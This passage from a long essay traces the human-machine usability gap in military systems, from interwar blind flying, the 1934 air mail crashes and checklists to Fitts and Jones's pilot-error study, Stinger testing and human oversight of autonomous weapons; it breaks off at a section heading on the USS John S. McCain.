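# The Human-Machine Usability Gap in Military Technology, from Interwar Aircraft to AI

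## What is the human-machine usability gap?

The human-machine usability gap is the difference between how well a military system performs with expert users in tests and with ordinary crews in service. It includes only the part of that difference caused by the users and their preparation. The gap is wide for a missile that test gunners fire well and line soldiers fire badly, and narrow for a rifle that recruits shoot nearly as well as their instructors. The idea covers topics that US Army researchers in the 1980s divided among human factors, manpower, personnel and training.

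The problem is older than the computer. Between the world wars, aircraft advanced faster than pilots' ability to fly them. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile, a highly automated weapon, shot down two friendly aircraft. Armed forces now also use AI that advises people on whom or what to strike, which adds another task that people may do badly.

### Measuring the gap

In a hypothetical example, expert gunners hit the target with a guided missile in 70% of test firings. Some years later, ordinary crews hit it in 35% of firings in service. The hit rate has fallen by 35 percentage points, or half, but the usability gap may be smaller than that because part of the drop may have nothing to do with the crews.

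Five things could account for it:

- Equipment failure: a battery dies, or a rocket motor does not light.
- Poor controls and displays: a gunner misreads a symbol or reaches for the wrong switch.
- Lack of skill: the crew has had too little practice, or too little aptitude to begin with.
- Poor organisation: warnings arrive late, the army moves gunners to other jobs as soon as they have learned this one, or doctrine (the official way of fighting with the weapon) puts it in the wrong place.
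- Enemy action, or conditions that the tests left out: the enemy jams the missile, or fog hides the target.

The usability gap includes only problems caused by poor controls, lack of skill or poor organisation. A bad display counts because it hinders the person reading it. A dead battery doesn't count because it would defeat even the best gunner, and a jammer that was missing from the tests is excluded because it might do the same.

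Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons contains a similar list. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes human error, failures of human-machine interaction, malfunctions, software errors and enemy cyber attack among the possible causes of failure. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the current version repeats the list.

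To find out how much of the lost half belongs to the crews, a tester would change one thing at a time. For the invented missile the results might look like this:

| Who fires | Weapon | Conditions | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Fresh from the factory | Test range | 70% |
| Experts | Ordinary service stock | Test range | 63% |
| Experts | Ordinary service stock | As in service, with a resisting enemy | 56% |
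| Ordinary crews | Ordinary service stock | As in service, with a resisting enemy | 35% |

Equipment failure costs seven points here, and the enemy and the weather another seven. The remaining 21 points are the usability gap.

Dividing those 21 points further is harder. Suppose clearer controls alone lift the ordinary crews from 35% to 43%, and longer training alone lifts them to 45%. These gains add up to 18 points, but making both changes might yield only 14, since a clear display leaves less for training to teach. In that case there is no single way to divide the gain between design and training, and it is more useful to ask which remedy is cheaper. Controls bad enough to hinder everyone also lower the experts' 70% as well as the crews' 35%, so the gap, defined this way, understates how much bad design hurts performance.

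The result also depends on who does the testing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, separates developmental testing, which checks a weapon against its technical specification, from operational testing, which checks whether it works in a realistic combat environment. Under US law, operational testing assesses a weapon's effectiveness "for use in combat by typical military users". A properly run operational test should therefore expose much of the gap before a weapon reaches the troops. But GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design*, a 1981 audit, found that the first test crews were usually the contractor's own technicians and engineers, who often had more skill and experience than the people who would later use the weapon.

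The US Army once made a rough version of this measurement for a real missile, the Stinger, which a single gunner fires at aircraft from the shoulder. Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, treated the effectiveness of the whole system as a product:

system effectiveness = equipment effectiveness × operator performance

Operator performance here means the share of targets against which the gunner carried out every step of the firing sequence correctly. If the equipment performs at 0.60 and the gunner at 0.83, the system performs at the product of the two, about 0.50. A designer who needs the system to reach 0.50 with equipment that performs at 0.60 can calculate that gunners must carry out every step correctly against five targets in six, and can then ask whether the army has such gunners.

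Stinger gunners mostly fell short of the required standard. The data came from two field tests, one over flat American terrain in good visibility and the other in West German mountains in poor visibility. The organisers had picked gunners for their ability at these tasks, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that they were all in the upper half of the Army's aptitude scale. Even these gunners reached the standard in only about half of 27 scenarios. The tests gave no separate figures for lower-scoring soldiers, so Nelson and colleagues projected them from results with Redeye, the Stinger's predecessor. Soldiers a little below the midpoint of the scale were projected to do 13% worse (the median across scenarios), and those further down 18% worse. These two groups made up 78% of the Army's Stinger gunners, and on this projection they met the standard in none of the scenarios.

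A loss of 13 to 18% is much smaller than the invented missile's loss of half, but it was enough to turn a weapon that passed about half the time into one that never passed. The figures are projections about aptitude, not hit rates from service, so they capture only one part of the gap. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that the Stinger was also an easy case, because most weapons need a crew, which makes the human side of the calculation far more complicated.

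### Why records seldom separate the causes

Nobody runs the full set of trials in wartime. Only records of firings, breakdowns and accidents survive, and they are poor evidence for telling the five causes apart.

One reason is the way failures are recorded. GAO found that the services attributed a failure to human error only when they could clearly identify a person as its cause. Hardware usually fails before anyone notices what the person did, and a broken part is easy to count, so the services tended to record human-caused failures as unreliable equipment. GAO mentioned indications that human error might cause more than half of all weapon-system failures, but this is a loose estimate that includes errors by maintainers as well as operators.

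A finding of operator error does not rule out other causes. GAO traced many early operator errors on two US Navy aircraft, the P-3 and the S-3, to badly designed displays and controls. With the Stinger, several causes combined. In *Reverse Engineering*, Promisel, Hartel and colleagues (1985) studied the development of four Army systems to learn why each had turned out as it did. They judged three of the Stinger gunner's tasks especially or unnecessarily hard: identifying the aircraft, estimating its range, and raising the launcher by the right amount before firing. Doctrine made the job harder, for example by leaving a gunner to deal with several aircraft coming in from the same direction. Many gunners also lacked the aptitude that the weapon required. When such a gunner missed, the design, the doctrine and the Army's choice of gunner had all contributed, so a report form with space for only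 one cause would have left out the other two.

Fatigue is hard to classify for a different reason. A crew in its third week without proper sleep faces a condition that the tests probably left out, which would put the loss outside the usability gap. But a better roster might have let them sleep, and a simpler display might have made their mistakes less serious. There is no clean rule, but it is reasonable to count the loss as part of the gap when different preparation, staffing or design would have prevented it, while admitting that careful analysts could disagree.

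### From manual control to full autonomy

The mistakes a crew can make depend on how much its machine does by itself. For example, a gun beside an airfield might have a radar that can track objects in the sky.

Under manual control, a gunner finds the target, aims the gun and fires. With a person *in the loop*, the radar finds and tracks the target and the gun aims itself, but it cannot fire until the person approves the shot. With a person *on the loop*, the gun selects its target and fires by itself unless the person stops it. Under full autonomy, the gun selects its target and fires, and nobody can intervene.

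Moving an operator from in the loop to on the loop changes what happens when the operator does nothing, even though the two consoles might be nearly identical. An inattentive operator in the loop lets an enemy aircraft through, while one on the loop lets the gun fire at whatever target it has selected, which may be an airliner.

The Pentagon's official terms divide the range a little differently. A *semi-autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, engages only targets a person has selected. Examples are the gun that waits for approval and a homing missile that steers itself to the aircraft a pilot chose. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to this category and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous,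 according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so a gun can be officially autonomous even when an attentive supervisor has a working stop button.

Whether an operator is in or on the loop is often a choice rather than a property of the machine. The defence company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security recounts that in 2023 its chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each target, which is in the loop. Short reaction times can also reduce the control an operator has in practice. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that has defended US warships since 1980 and has an automatic mode. A missile skimming the sea may leave two or three seconds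 to react. A sailor with a stop button is formally on the loop, but the button is close to useless in that time.

### Three jobs for the human

Three human roles recur in the history of military machines. They call for different abilities, and they need different measurements.

The oldest task is to fly or fire the machine. Failure tends to be visible, since the aircraft crashes or the shell misses, and operators get quick feedback from practice.

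The next task is to supervise an automated weapon. Engineers call this *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for a system, watching it and intervening when needed, instead of operating it directly. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the Patriot missile to argue that supervision is a different kind of work from manual control. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules on human control.

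The third role is to judge a recommendation. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers information and recommends an action, such as a target to strike, for a person to decide on. The person is in the loop, at least formally, but an analyst who approves a recommended target may see little beyond what the software has put together, while a gunner who approves a shot may be able to look at the aircraft. Weapons policy fits this role poorly. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall.

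For supervisors and judges, a plain success rate can make a large gap look small. Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Unsupervised, it is right 95% of the time. Expert supervisors catch 40 of the 50 errors and raise that to 99%, while ordinary supervisors catch ten and raise it to 96%. On the scale used for the invented missile, the gap is only three points. Yet 40 wrong decisions go through under the ordinary supervisors, four times as many as under the experts, and the difference is serious if each one is an attack on a friendly aircraft. A proper test would therefore include enough machine errors to show who catches them. It would also count the correct decisions that people wrongly block, because a supervisor who blocks everything catches every error.

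American testing policy partly addresses this gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers of AI-enabled systems to evaluate usability and the human-machine team as well as the AI model, though it does not yet apply to generative AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly says that technical measures of an AI system's performance may not reflect how it performs in operations.

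### What might carry over to AI

Hawley thinks many features of the old cases carry over to AI. Hawley concedes that automation has improved, but thinks the lessons about what remains for the human to do, and how hard it is to prepare for, still apply. This is plausible for anything that depends on people and institutions, because officers' attention spans did not change when the software did, and an army that once cut training to save money can do it again.

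Other features of the aircraft case may not transfer to AI. Pilots took months to master an aircraft's controls, but an operator can learn to click through a list of recommended targets in an afternoon, so a lack of skill may be much harder to see. AI models also depend heavily on their operating conditions, in ways that the Department of Defense manual calls difficult to anticipate, and they may change after they enter service. The experts' score, which is the baseline for measuring the gap, can then go out of date.

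The historical evidence is biased because people investigate failures far more often than successes. GAO deliberately picked weapons that had shown significant problems, which was sensible for an audit meant to find causes. Boards of inquiry meet after a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, while a crew that rightly holds its fire leaves few records. The well-documented cases are therefore good evidence of how usability gaps arise but poor evidence of how common or wide they are. Estimating that would require a count of uneventful uses and a list of the machines that ordinary crews learned to use without trouble.

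## Why did aircraft outrun their pilots between the world wars?

In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers built aircraft that could climb higher, turn harder and fly in worse weather than their pilots could handle. Better oxygen equipment solved much of the problem at high altitude. Flying in cloud was a harder problem, because pilots who cannot see the ground have to ignore the sense of balance they have relied on all their lives. The US Army took well over a decade to make that skill routine.

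### Thin air and tight turns

A breath of air at 30,000 feet holds less than a third of the oxygen it holds at sea level. In 1928 Lieutenant William Bleakley was descending through 32,000 feet after a high-altitude practice flight when he found he could not move his hand or raise his head. *Aviation in the U.S. Army, 1919-1939* (Maurer, 1987) quotes his account of watching the second hand of the clock and trying to count, to make sure he was still conscious. He could move again at about 25,000 feet. That September Lieutenant James Doolittle and a photographer, Captain Albert Stevens, flew at 37,200 feet for about 20 minutes without enough oxygen for both of them. Stevens passed out, and Doolittle was only half conscious when he pointed the nose down.

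The Army already owned a low-pressure chamber that it could have used to study these effects on the ground. But its School of Aviation Medicine left the chamber behind when it moved to Texas in 1926, and the chamber ended up unused in a storeroom in Ohio.

Faster aircraft could make pilots black out in turns. An aircraft flying a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*, so doubling the speed on the same circle quadruples the force on the pilot. On a radius of 200 metres, the turn adds a force about equal to the pilot's weight at 100 miles an hour, and about four times that at 200. At around that force, the heart can no longer pump enough blood up to the eyes and brain, and the pilot loses vision and then consciousness. *The Problem with Pilots*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the historian Timothy Schultz's 2018 book of the same name, describes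 pilots, engineers and flight surgeons (doctors who look after aircrew) working together on blackout and oxygen starvation.

Neither problem is a clear example of the usability gap. Doolittle was among the best pilots alive, but thin air disabled him much as it would have disabled a novice. By contrast, some pilots learned to fly well in cloud, though most could not do it at all.

### How a pilot loses control in cloud

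The sense of turning comes from three small loops of fluid in each inner ear. When the head starts to turn, the loops move with it, but the fluid lags behind and bends a sensor. In a steady turn, friction brings the fluid up to the same speed, usually within about 20 seconds, and the sensor straightens, so the pilot no longer feels the turn. The feeling of weight doesn't help, because in a properly banked turn the combined pull of gravity and the turn presses the pilot straight into the seat, just as in level flight.

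Suppose a pilot enters cloud and the left wing sinks too slowly to feel. The aircraft begins to turn left, but the pilot still feels level. Because the tilted wings no longer direct all their lift upwards, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot, believing the wings are level, mistakes this for a simple dive and pulls back on the stick, which tightens the turn and steepens the descent into what pilots call a graveyard spiral.

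A pilot who does level the wings gets a new false sensation. The fluid keeps moving after the turn stops and bends the sensor the other way, so the aircraft now seems to be turning right. The pilot's natural response is to bank left, which puts the aircraft back into the spiral.

David Myers, an Army flight surgeon, demonstrated the effect in a revolving chair. Pilots with their eyes closed could not tell whether they were turning or in which direction. In January 1926 Myers tried it on Captain William Ocker, an experienced pilot, who failed like the rest. Ocker came back with a box containing a turn indicator, an instrument in which a gyroscope moves a needle to show the direction of turn. He gave the right answer every time when he looked into the box while Myers spun the chair.

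The demonstration convinced many pilots on the ground to trust the instrument, but following it in the air was harder. *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020), an interview about Schultz's book, describes how pilots whose instruments and senses disagreed in cloud tended to conclude that the instruments had gone haywire. Even pilots who knew better could fall back on instinct when they had vertigo, according to *The Evolution of Instrument Flying in the U.S. Army* (McIntosh, 1988). Ocker tested pilots between 1929 and 1932 and found that fewer than 3% could keep control in bad weather for more than 20 minutes. He was campaigning for instrument training, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it suggests that ordinary flying experience gave almost no protection.

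Accident records obscured the problem, as later weapon records obscured human error. In 1921–22, Army investigators blamed weather for 5% of accidents and left 55% uninvestigated or unexplained. Ocker suspected that many of the unexplained crashes happened because pilots lost control in cloud. Flight surgeons, who investigated separately, blamed weather three times as often as the aviators did.

### Blind flight and the slow start of training

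By the end of the 1920s, engineers had most of the equipment that blind flight required. On 24 September 1929 Doolittle took off from Mitchel Field, New York, under a hood that hid everything outside the cockpit. He had a sensitive altimeter, a gyroscope that held a steady heading, a radio beam to follow and an artificial horizon, which shows a miniature aircraft tilting against a level line. He climbed to 1,000 feet, turned back past the field, turned again to line up with it and landed. A safety pilot who could see out flew with him. Doolittle remembered the landing as "sloppy", but he had flown from take-off to touchdown on instruments alone. In May 1932 Lieutenant Albert Hegenberger made the same kind of flight without a safety pilot.

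Doolittle urged the Air Corps, the Army's air arm from 1926, to equip its aircraft and train its pilots for instrument flight. Ocker had already asked it several times, without success, to adopt his course. The Air Corps began teaching instrument flight in 1930, but only to advanced students, who got about ten hours in the air and two in the classroom. Few training aircraft had the instruments, there were no manuals, and qualified instructors were scarce. The Air Corps also ordered its existing pilots to practise instrument flight every year but didn't test them.

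Airlines adopted instrument training faster. McIntosh reports that by 1932 every commercial pilot had to complete extensive instrument training and pass a strict check flight to get a licence. Civil aviation had already learned from fatal crashes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*, 12 of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired to fly the mail died in crashes in 1919 and 1920. In 1922 its pilots went a whole year without a fatal accident.

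The Army had a warning in September 1933, when seven of its aircraft ran into fog over New York at night. Three crews bailed out, and only two of the other four aircraft reached their home field.

### The air mail operation of 1934

On 9 February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts because of suspected fraud and collusion. The Air Corps had ten days to take over. Its chief, General Benjamin Foulois, had assured the Post Office that it could do the job, partly because he hoped to restore its shrunken budget. The Army planned to fly less than a third of the airlines' daily mail mileage, but more than half of its flying was at night, in some of the worst winter weather in memory.

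Foulois drew mainly on combat squadrons and left the flying schools and test centres largely alone, although he told Congress that he had assigned his most experienced pilots. Of about 262 pilots who flew the mail, 140 had less than two years' flying experience, and only 31 had more than 50 hours of night flying. Two had more than 50 hours on instruments, real or simulated, and 214 had fewer than 25. Army pilots flew about 200 hours a year, compared with about 900 for airline pilots.

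Army aircraft were also poorly equipped. Their radios could transmit about 15 miles, compared with 100 for the airlines' sets. The Air Corps owned 274 directional gyros and 460 artificial horizons but was saving most of them for future aircraft. Mechanics now rushed to install them, sometimes with baling wire, and often placed them below the pilot's line of sight and without protection from vibration. Maurer traces at least one death to these installations. Lieutenant Otto Wienecke, who had more than 1,000 flying hours, flew into the ground in heavy snow with an artificial horizon mounted in front of his knees. The instrument gave a false indication when read from above, and he probably thought he was level while he was descending.

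Three pilots died on practice flights before the service opened on 19 February. A week into the operation, crashes had killed five airmen in all and destroyed eight aircraft. After four more men died on 9 March, Roosevelt demanded changes and Foulois suspended flights for a week. McIntosh counts 66 accidents, 12 deaths and 15 serious injuries by the time the operation closed on 1 June.

Maurer's details suggest that the accidents had causes besides poor instrument training. The O-38E observation aircraft tended to spin when ground crews loaded its baggage compartment with mail. A young pilot crashed because he let one fuel tank run dry and had no time to switch to the other. Skill on instruments also did not protect pilots in an unfamiliar aircraft. The Army called up more than 50 airline pilots, and one of them died in a spin on a training flight two days after reporting for duty.

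Accidents fell after flights resumed on 19 March, but by then the Army had remounted the instruments, given pilots more practice and cut scheduled night flying from 23,000 miles a day to 4,800. The weather was also improving. Because these changes coincided, nobody can say how many of the 12 deaths better training alone would have prevented. But five of the ten pilots at the controls in fatal accidents had left flying school within the previous year, which points to a serious lack of preparation.

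### Fifteen years of catching up

The scandal brought money and new rules. A War Department committee under Newton Baker, a former Secretary of War, recommended 300 flying hours a year for each pilot, with more instrument, night and bad-weather practice. The Air Corps had already doubled students' instrument time to about 20 hours. In 1935 it began testing all its pilots on instrument flying every six months, and over the next two years it fitted radios and training hoods to most of its aircraft.

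The Air Corps also bought its first simulators, ordering six Link Trainers in 1934. Edwin Link, whose family built organs, had patented a small dummy aircraft that tilted and turned on bellows as the student moved the controls. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Link Trainer*, most of his early sales were to amusement parks. An hour in a Link cost five cents in electricity, compared with ten dollars in fuel for a training aircraft, and students who lost control were not hurt. The American services had bought 7,316 by 1945. The Army later estimated that Links had saved 243 lives during the war, but this figure depends on guessing how many students would have died learning the same things in the air.

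Enforcement of the 1935 reforms was lax, however, and many older pilots still saw cloud as a reason to stay on the ground. In late 1942, an Army investigation found instructors who were unqualified and new graduates who disliked flying on instruments and had little confidence in their ability to do it.

Army schools were also still teaching an outdated method. They taught students to control the aircraft by the turn needle, the slip ball and the airspeed, correcting one after another in a continuous cycle, and told them not to picture how the aircraft was tilted. An artificial horizon shows this tilt directly. By the early 1940s it was standard equipment on Army aircraft, and the Navy and the airlines were already teaching pilots to fly by it. Colonel Joe Duckworth, an airline pilot recalled by the Army, adapted the Navy's course for his own school in 1942, and the Army adopted the method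 everywhere in June 1943. The Army also opened schools for instrument instructors and required every pilot to requalify annually.

By 1947 a student spent 55 hours flying on instruments and 40 more in a Link trainer. The next year the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and American and British crews supplied the city by air for 13 months, flying in all weather, at times with a take-off or landing every 90 seconds. McIntosh reports that the airlift's accident rate was half that of the rest of the US Air Force. The comparison slightly favors the airlift, since the rest of the Air Force presumably included student pilots, but the contrast with 1934 is still striking.

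### The Model 299 and the checklist

On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, the four-engined prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off at Wright Field, Ohio. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes its crew as "very experienced". *Model 299 Crash*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reports that the Army's board of inquiry ruled out structural failure, engine failure and the automatic pilot. The rudder and the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, were still locked.

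Locks stop the wind from banging an aircraft's control surfaces about on the ground. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* prints an explanation by a survivor of the Model 299 crash of why nobody noticed the locks were still engaged. On earlier aircraft, the lock was a piece of wood with a red streamer, which anyone walking past could see. The Model 299's locks were pins inside the control surfaces, which the crew released from the cockpit. Neither the survivor nor the pilot, Major Ployer Hill, had released them, and Hill died of his injuries.

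The mistake happened because the new bomber gave its crew more to remember than earlier aircraft had, including one thing that could no longer be seen, and not because they lacked flying skill. MOAA's *Model 299* quotes the Air Force museum's view that pilots now needed "consistent, repeatable steps". A checklist provides those steps at almost no cost, and it works for forgetful experts as well as beginners.

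The crash that is usually credited with producing the checklist probably only hastened an idea that growing complexity would have forced on the services anyway. *Not Flying by the Book* (Bohn, 2013), a draft study of how air forces adopted written procedures, reports that the B-17 manual of July 1937 had three checklists with 30 items in total. But a Navy manual for a much simpler dive bomber had already included checklists in April of that year.

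Checklists were one part of what Bohn calls standard procedure flying. The other parts were detailed written sequences for each task, and tables that gave the right speed or engine setting for the conditions. American training manuals taught all of this by the middle of the war, but the squadrons' habits varied:

- Heavy-bomber crews adopted the whole system by 1944, because General Curtis LeMay and other commanders forced it on them.
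- American fighter pilots used checklists for take-off and landing and mostly ignored the rest. Their commanders prized daring. When Lieutenant Richard Bong flew down San Francisco's main street, his general tore up the report against him, and Bong became the highest-scoring American fighter pilot in history.
- The US Navy taught the system but did not enforce it until the 1960s, after heavy losses in the change to jets. Of 1,261 F-8 Crusader fighters built, 1,106 had mishaps, though early design flaws caused some of these.

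Bohn blames the delay on pilots' culture. Senior pilots saw written procedures as an insult to their skill. They had fewer accidents than novices, so they had little personal reason to change, and novices copied them. Bohn works largely from memoirs and manuals, and admits there are too few first-hand accounts for a statistical study. The explanation fits the pattern but would be hard to prove.

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) was slower still. Before the war its pilots did very little instrument flying, and its Gladiator fighter had no artificial horizon. The RAF issued its first pilots' manuals for particular aircraft in about 1939. That year an RAF squadron in India changed from wood-and-fabric biplanes to the Blenheim, a fast twin-engined bomber. The only documentation was a set of handwritten notes, which gave the pilots their first explanation of an artificial horizon. Some had flown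 the Blenheim for two hours when the squadron left for Singapore, 3,000 miles away. About half the aircraft arrived, and one crew died in a monsoon cloud.

Yet the RAF owned 200 Link trainers in 1939, when the US Army had 40, and *The RAF's Leading Role in the Development and Application of Synthetic Training* places the RAF's bomber force at the forefront of simulator training. A squadron in India may have been worse prepared than those at home. But these simulators did not make the RAF an all-weather force, and in 1941 its bombers still had great trouble finding their targets at night.

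### Did machines or training close the gap?

Schultz argues that the pilot had become the weakest part of the aircraft, and that engineers and physicians dealt with this partly by changing the pilot's job. In Schultz's view, Myers's great contribution was to show that disorientation is a normal reaction of a healthy body, not a sign of poor skill. Practice at "feeling" the aircraft would therefore never help, and pilots had to rely on instruments instead of their senses. Machines took over other tasks entirely. In 1937 Captain George Holloman took off and then did not touch the controls while the aircraft flew round and landed itself. The same year Henry Arnold, who later commanded the Army's air forces, responded to a run of careless accidents by calling for less reliance on the human flyer and more on the "mechanical pilot". Pilots came to manage complicated systems and, Schultz says, in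 some ways to serve them.

The thesis is strongest on altitude, because no amount of training would have kept Bleakley's arm moving at 32,000 feet. It also explains part of the progress in flying through cloud, where the artificial horizon made the task easier and pilots therefore needed less training.

The Army's aircraft had artificial horizons before its schools taught anyone to use them properly. In August 1942 the general in charge of training complained that pilots were endangering lives because they did not understand their gyroscopic instruments. The airlines had access to the same inventions, and Arnold reckoned that 90% of their pilots had learned to fly in the Army, so a difference in talent is unlikely to explain the Army's delay. The airlines' advantage was compulsory training, strict tests and constant practice.

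Many Army pilots resisted instruments, dismissing them as a crutch, and Ocker faced a court martial and two hearings on his sanity during his campaign, though he kept his career. McIntosh also points to small budgets, crude early equipment and a mission that seemed not to require flying in cloud, since fighter pilots had to see their targets. Peacetime squadrons had less reason to fly in bad weather than airlines, which lost money when their planes stayed on the ground. Engineers and doctors made it possible to fly safely in cloud, but training and institutional priorities seem to explain most of the delay between Doolittle's flight and the time when pilots could do so routinely.

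Checklists fit only half of Schultz's thesis. They changed the pilot's role from relying on memory and judgement to following a set sequence, but they did not transfer any work to a machine. The Navy's experience also shows how much preparation could achieve with the same aircraft. In 1959, its new units for training pilots on a specific jet before they joined a squadron had been running for about a year. Among A-4 attack pilots, 4% of those trained in these units had accidents with pilot-related causes, compared with 11% of those trained conventionally. As far as Bohn's account shows, the Navy did not assign pilots to the two groups at random, but the difference is large.

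### How long did it take?

Any estimate depends on when a technique counts as available and when a skill counts as routine. In the table, instrument flying counts as available from Doolittle's flight, and checklists from the manuals of 1937. A skill counts as routine once the organisation had taught it to everyone, tested it and used it in normal operations.

| Skill | Organisation | Available | Routine | Years |
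|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flying | US airlines | 1929 | 1932 | 3 |
| Instrument flying | US Army | 1929 | 1943–48 | 14–19 |
| Checklists and procedures | US Army heavy bombers | 1937 | 1944 | 7 |
| Checklists and procedures | US Navy | 1937 | late 1960s | about 30 |

The first row understates how long the airlines took, because they were already flying by radio beacon in bad weather before 1929. Counting from the early 1920s, when the Army had a reliable turn indicator, would add about seven years to both instrument-flying rows. McIntosh puts the Army's whole development at 30 years, from 1918 to 1948, but that includes the time it took to invent the equipment.

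In the two quickest cases, the organizations were under pressure to change. Airlines could not keep a timetable without instrument flying, and the bomber commanders of 1943 thought their campaign might fail unless crews flew more precisely. The Army of the early 1930s faced no such pressure until it had to carry the mail.

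## How much of the gap comes from badly designed controls and displays?

By 1945 American pilots had good instruments and far better training than the men who flew the mail, yet they still flew sound aircraft into the ground. Investigators usually blamed pilot error. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the Army's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, suspected that many of these errors came from the cockpit's layout, and they asked pilots for evidence.

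### The mistakes pilots reported

Fitts and Jones (1947) report in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* that their team interviewed 50 pilots individually and 50 more in groups of five to ten. They also handed out printed forms and got 524 back. Each pilot anonymously described a mistake he had made or had watched someone else make. They collected 460 accounts of errors with controls and 270 of errors with instruments.

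Walsh recounts in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* that, in the accounts about controls, pilots had used the wrong control, adjusted the right one badly, forgotten it or been unable to reach it. Using the wrong control, such as lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear, made up half of the total, according to a newspaper summary of the Air Force's findings. Its headline, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, was roughly the opinion that Fitts and Jones were trying to change.

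The errors with instruments fell into nine groups:

| What went wrong | Share of 270 errors |
|---|---|
| Misreading a dial with several pointers, or with a number in a window | 18% |
| Reading a direction backwards | 17% |
| Misunderstanding a hand signal, warning light or radio signal | 14% |
| Not seeing the markings clearly | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another, or failing to find it | 13% |
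| Trusting an instrument that had failed | 9% |
| Misreading a mark on a scale | 6% |
| Believing bodily sensations instead of the instrument | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 4% |

The altimeter caused the most trouble. It had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or 2,000 steps on a dial less than three inches across. Its makers therefore gave it three pointers, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. At 3,950 feet the thousands pointer stands almost on the 4, so a pilot who glances at it may read 4,950. Thirty-six pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet, and in most altimeter errors the pilot believed he was higher than he was. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew his whole approach 1,000 feet too low. The bomber hit a field short of the runway and bounced, and he landed it with a ruined nose wheel.

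After his generator failed, a student flying a P-38 fighter misread his engine-speed gauge, which showed the thousands in a small window. He set the propellers to about 1,600 revolutions a minute, thinking they were at 2,600. When he had to abandon his landing and climb away, the engines could not produce enough power, and he came down in the water.

Pilots misread even the artificial horizon, which had made flying in cloud much easier. In 19 of the accounts, a pilot mistook the direction of the bank and so risked steepening it when he meant to correct it.

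Fitts and Jones concluded that these errors were not confined to any level of experience. Pilots in command had made 125 of the 270. Fitts and Jones thought that better instruments could eliminate most of the errors, but only after much more research. If they were right about experience, the usability gap understates the effect of bad designs like a confusing altimeter, which misleads test pilots as well as squadron pilots.

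### What the accounts cannot prove

Fitts and Jones wrote that their study assumed that design causes pilot error, though people often cite the study as proof of this. They said other data supported the assumption. Their categories show where a redesign might help, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

Volunteers also choose what to report. Only 187 of the 524 forms described an error with an instrument, noticeably fewer than for controls. Fitts and Jones suggested that pilots might make fewer errors with instruments, or might not notice or remember the errors they make. The data cannot show which explanation is right. Pilots who died after misreading an instrument could not fill in a form, although a witness sometimes could.

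No one counted the flights on which nothing went wrong. Of the accounts that gave a time of day, 80 described night flights and 140 described day flights. Fitts and Jones inferred that errors were more likely at night, since most flying was done by day, but they gave no flying hours from which to calculate a rate. They also had no control group flying the same missions with a better altimeter. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1949), Fitts described such surveys as a way to find problems worth studying, and distinguished them from carefully controlled experiments.

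The categories for control errors do at least apply outside aviation. Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, asked people similar questions about cars and computers. The control errors were very similar for both and fitted the old categories, but the instrument categories fitted less well.

Fitts had a better argument for paying attention to the human part of a system, and it is a matter of arithmetic. When the errors of a machine and its operator are unrelated, their typical sizes combine as squares:

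total error² = machine error² + human error²

In Fitts's example the machine's error is 10 and the human's is 50, for a total of 51. A perfect machine would reduce the total only to 50, while halving the human error to 25 would reduce it to about 27. So engineers who keep refining the more accurate part of a system are mostly wasting their effort. However, the formula does not show whether to halve the human error with training or with a better dial, and it needs a correction when the machine's faults mislead the operator.

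### Chapanis and the shape of a lever

Alphonse Chapanis, another psychologist at the laboratory, had already tried a redesign during the war. Pilots of the B-17 and some other aircraft kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. Chapanis saw that the two controls looked almost the same, sat side by side and were used one after the other. He fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

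The best evidence for his diagnosis is that pilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were some distance apart and worked in different ways, did not make the mistake. They had come through the same training system as the bomber pilots, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the bomber pilots' errors. The comparison is imperfect, since transport crews did different work and may have been less exhausted when they landed.

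The evidence that the new levers solved the problem is weaker. Walsh reports that they "virtually eliminated" the confusion, but gives no accident figures from before and after. Aircraft makers around the world adopted the shapes, which shows that the idea convinced them and that it was cheap. The change probably worked, but without those figures we can't tell how many aircraft it saved. Shaped levers also don't help pilots who forget to lower the landing gear, an error that checklists address.

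### The USS John S. McCain

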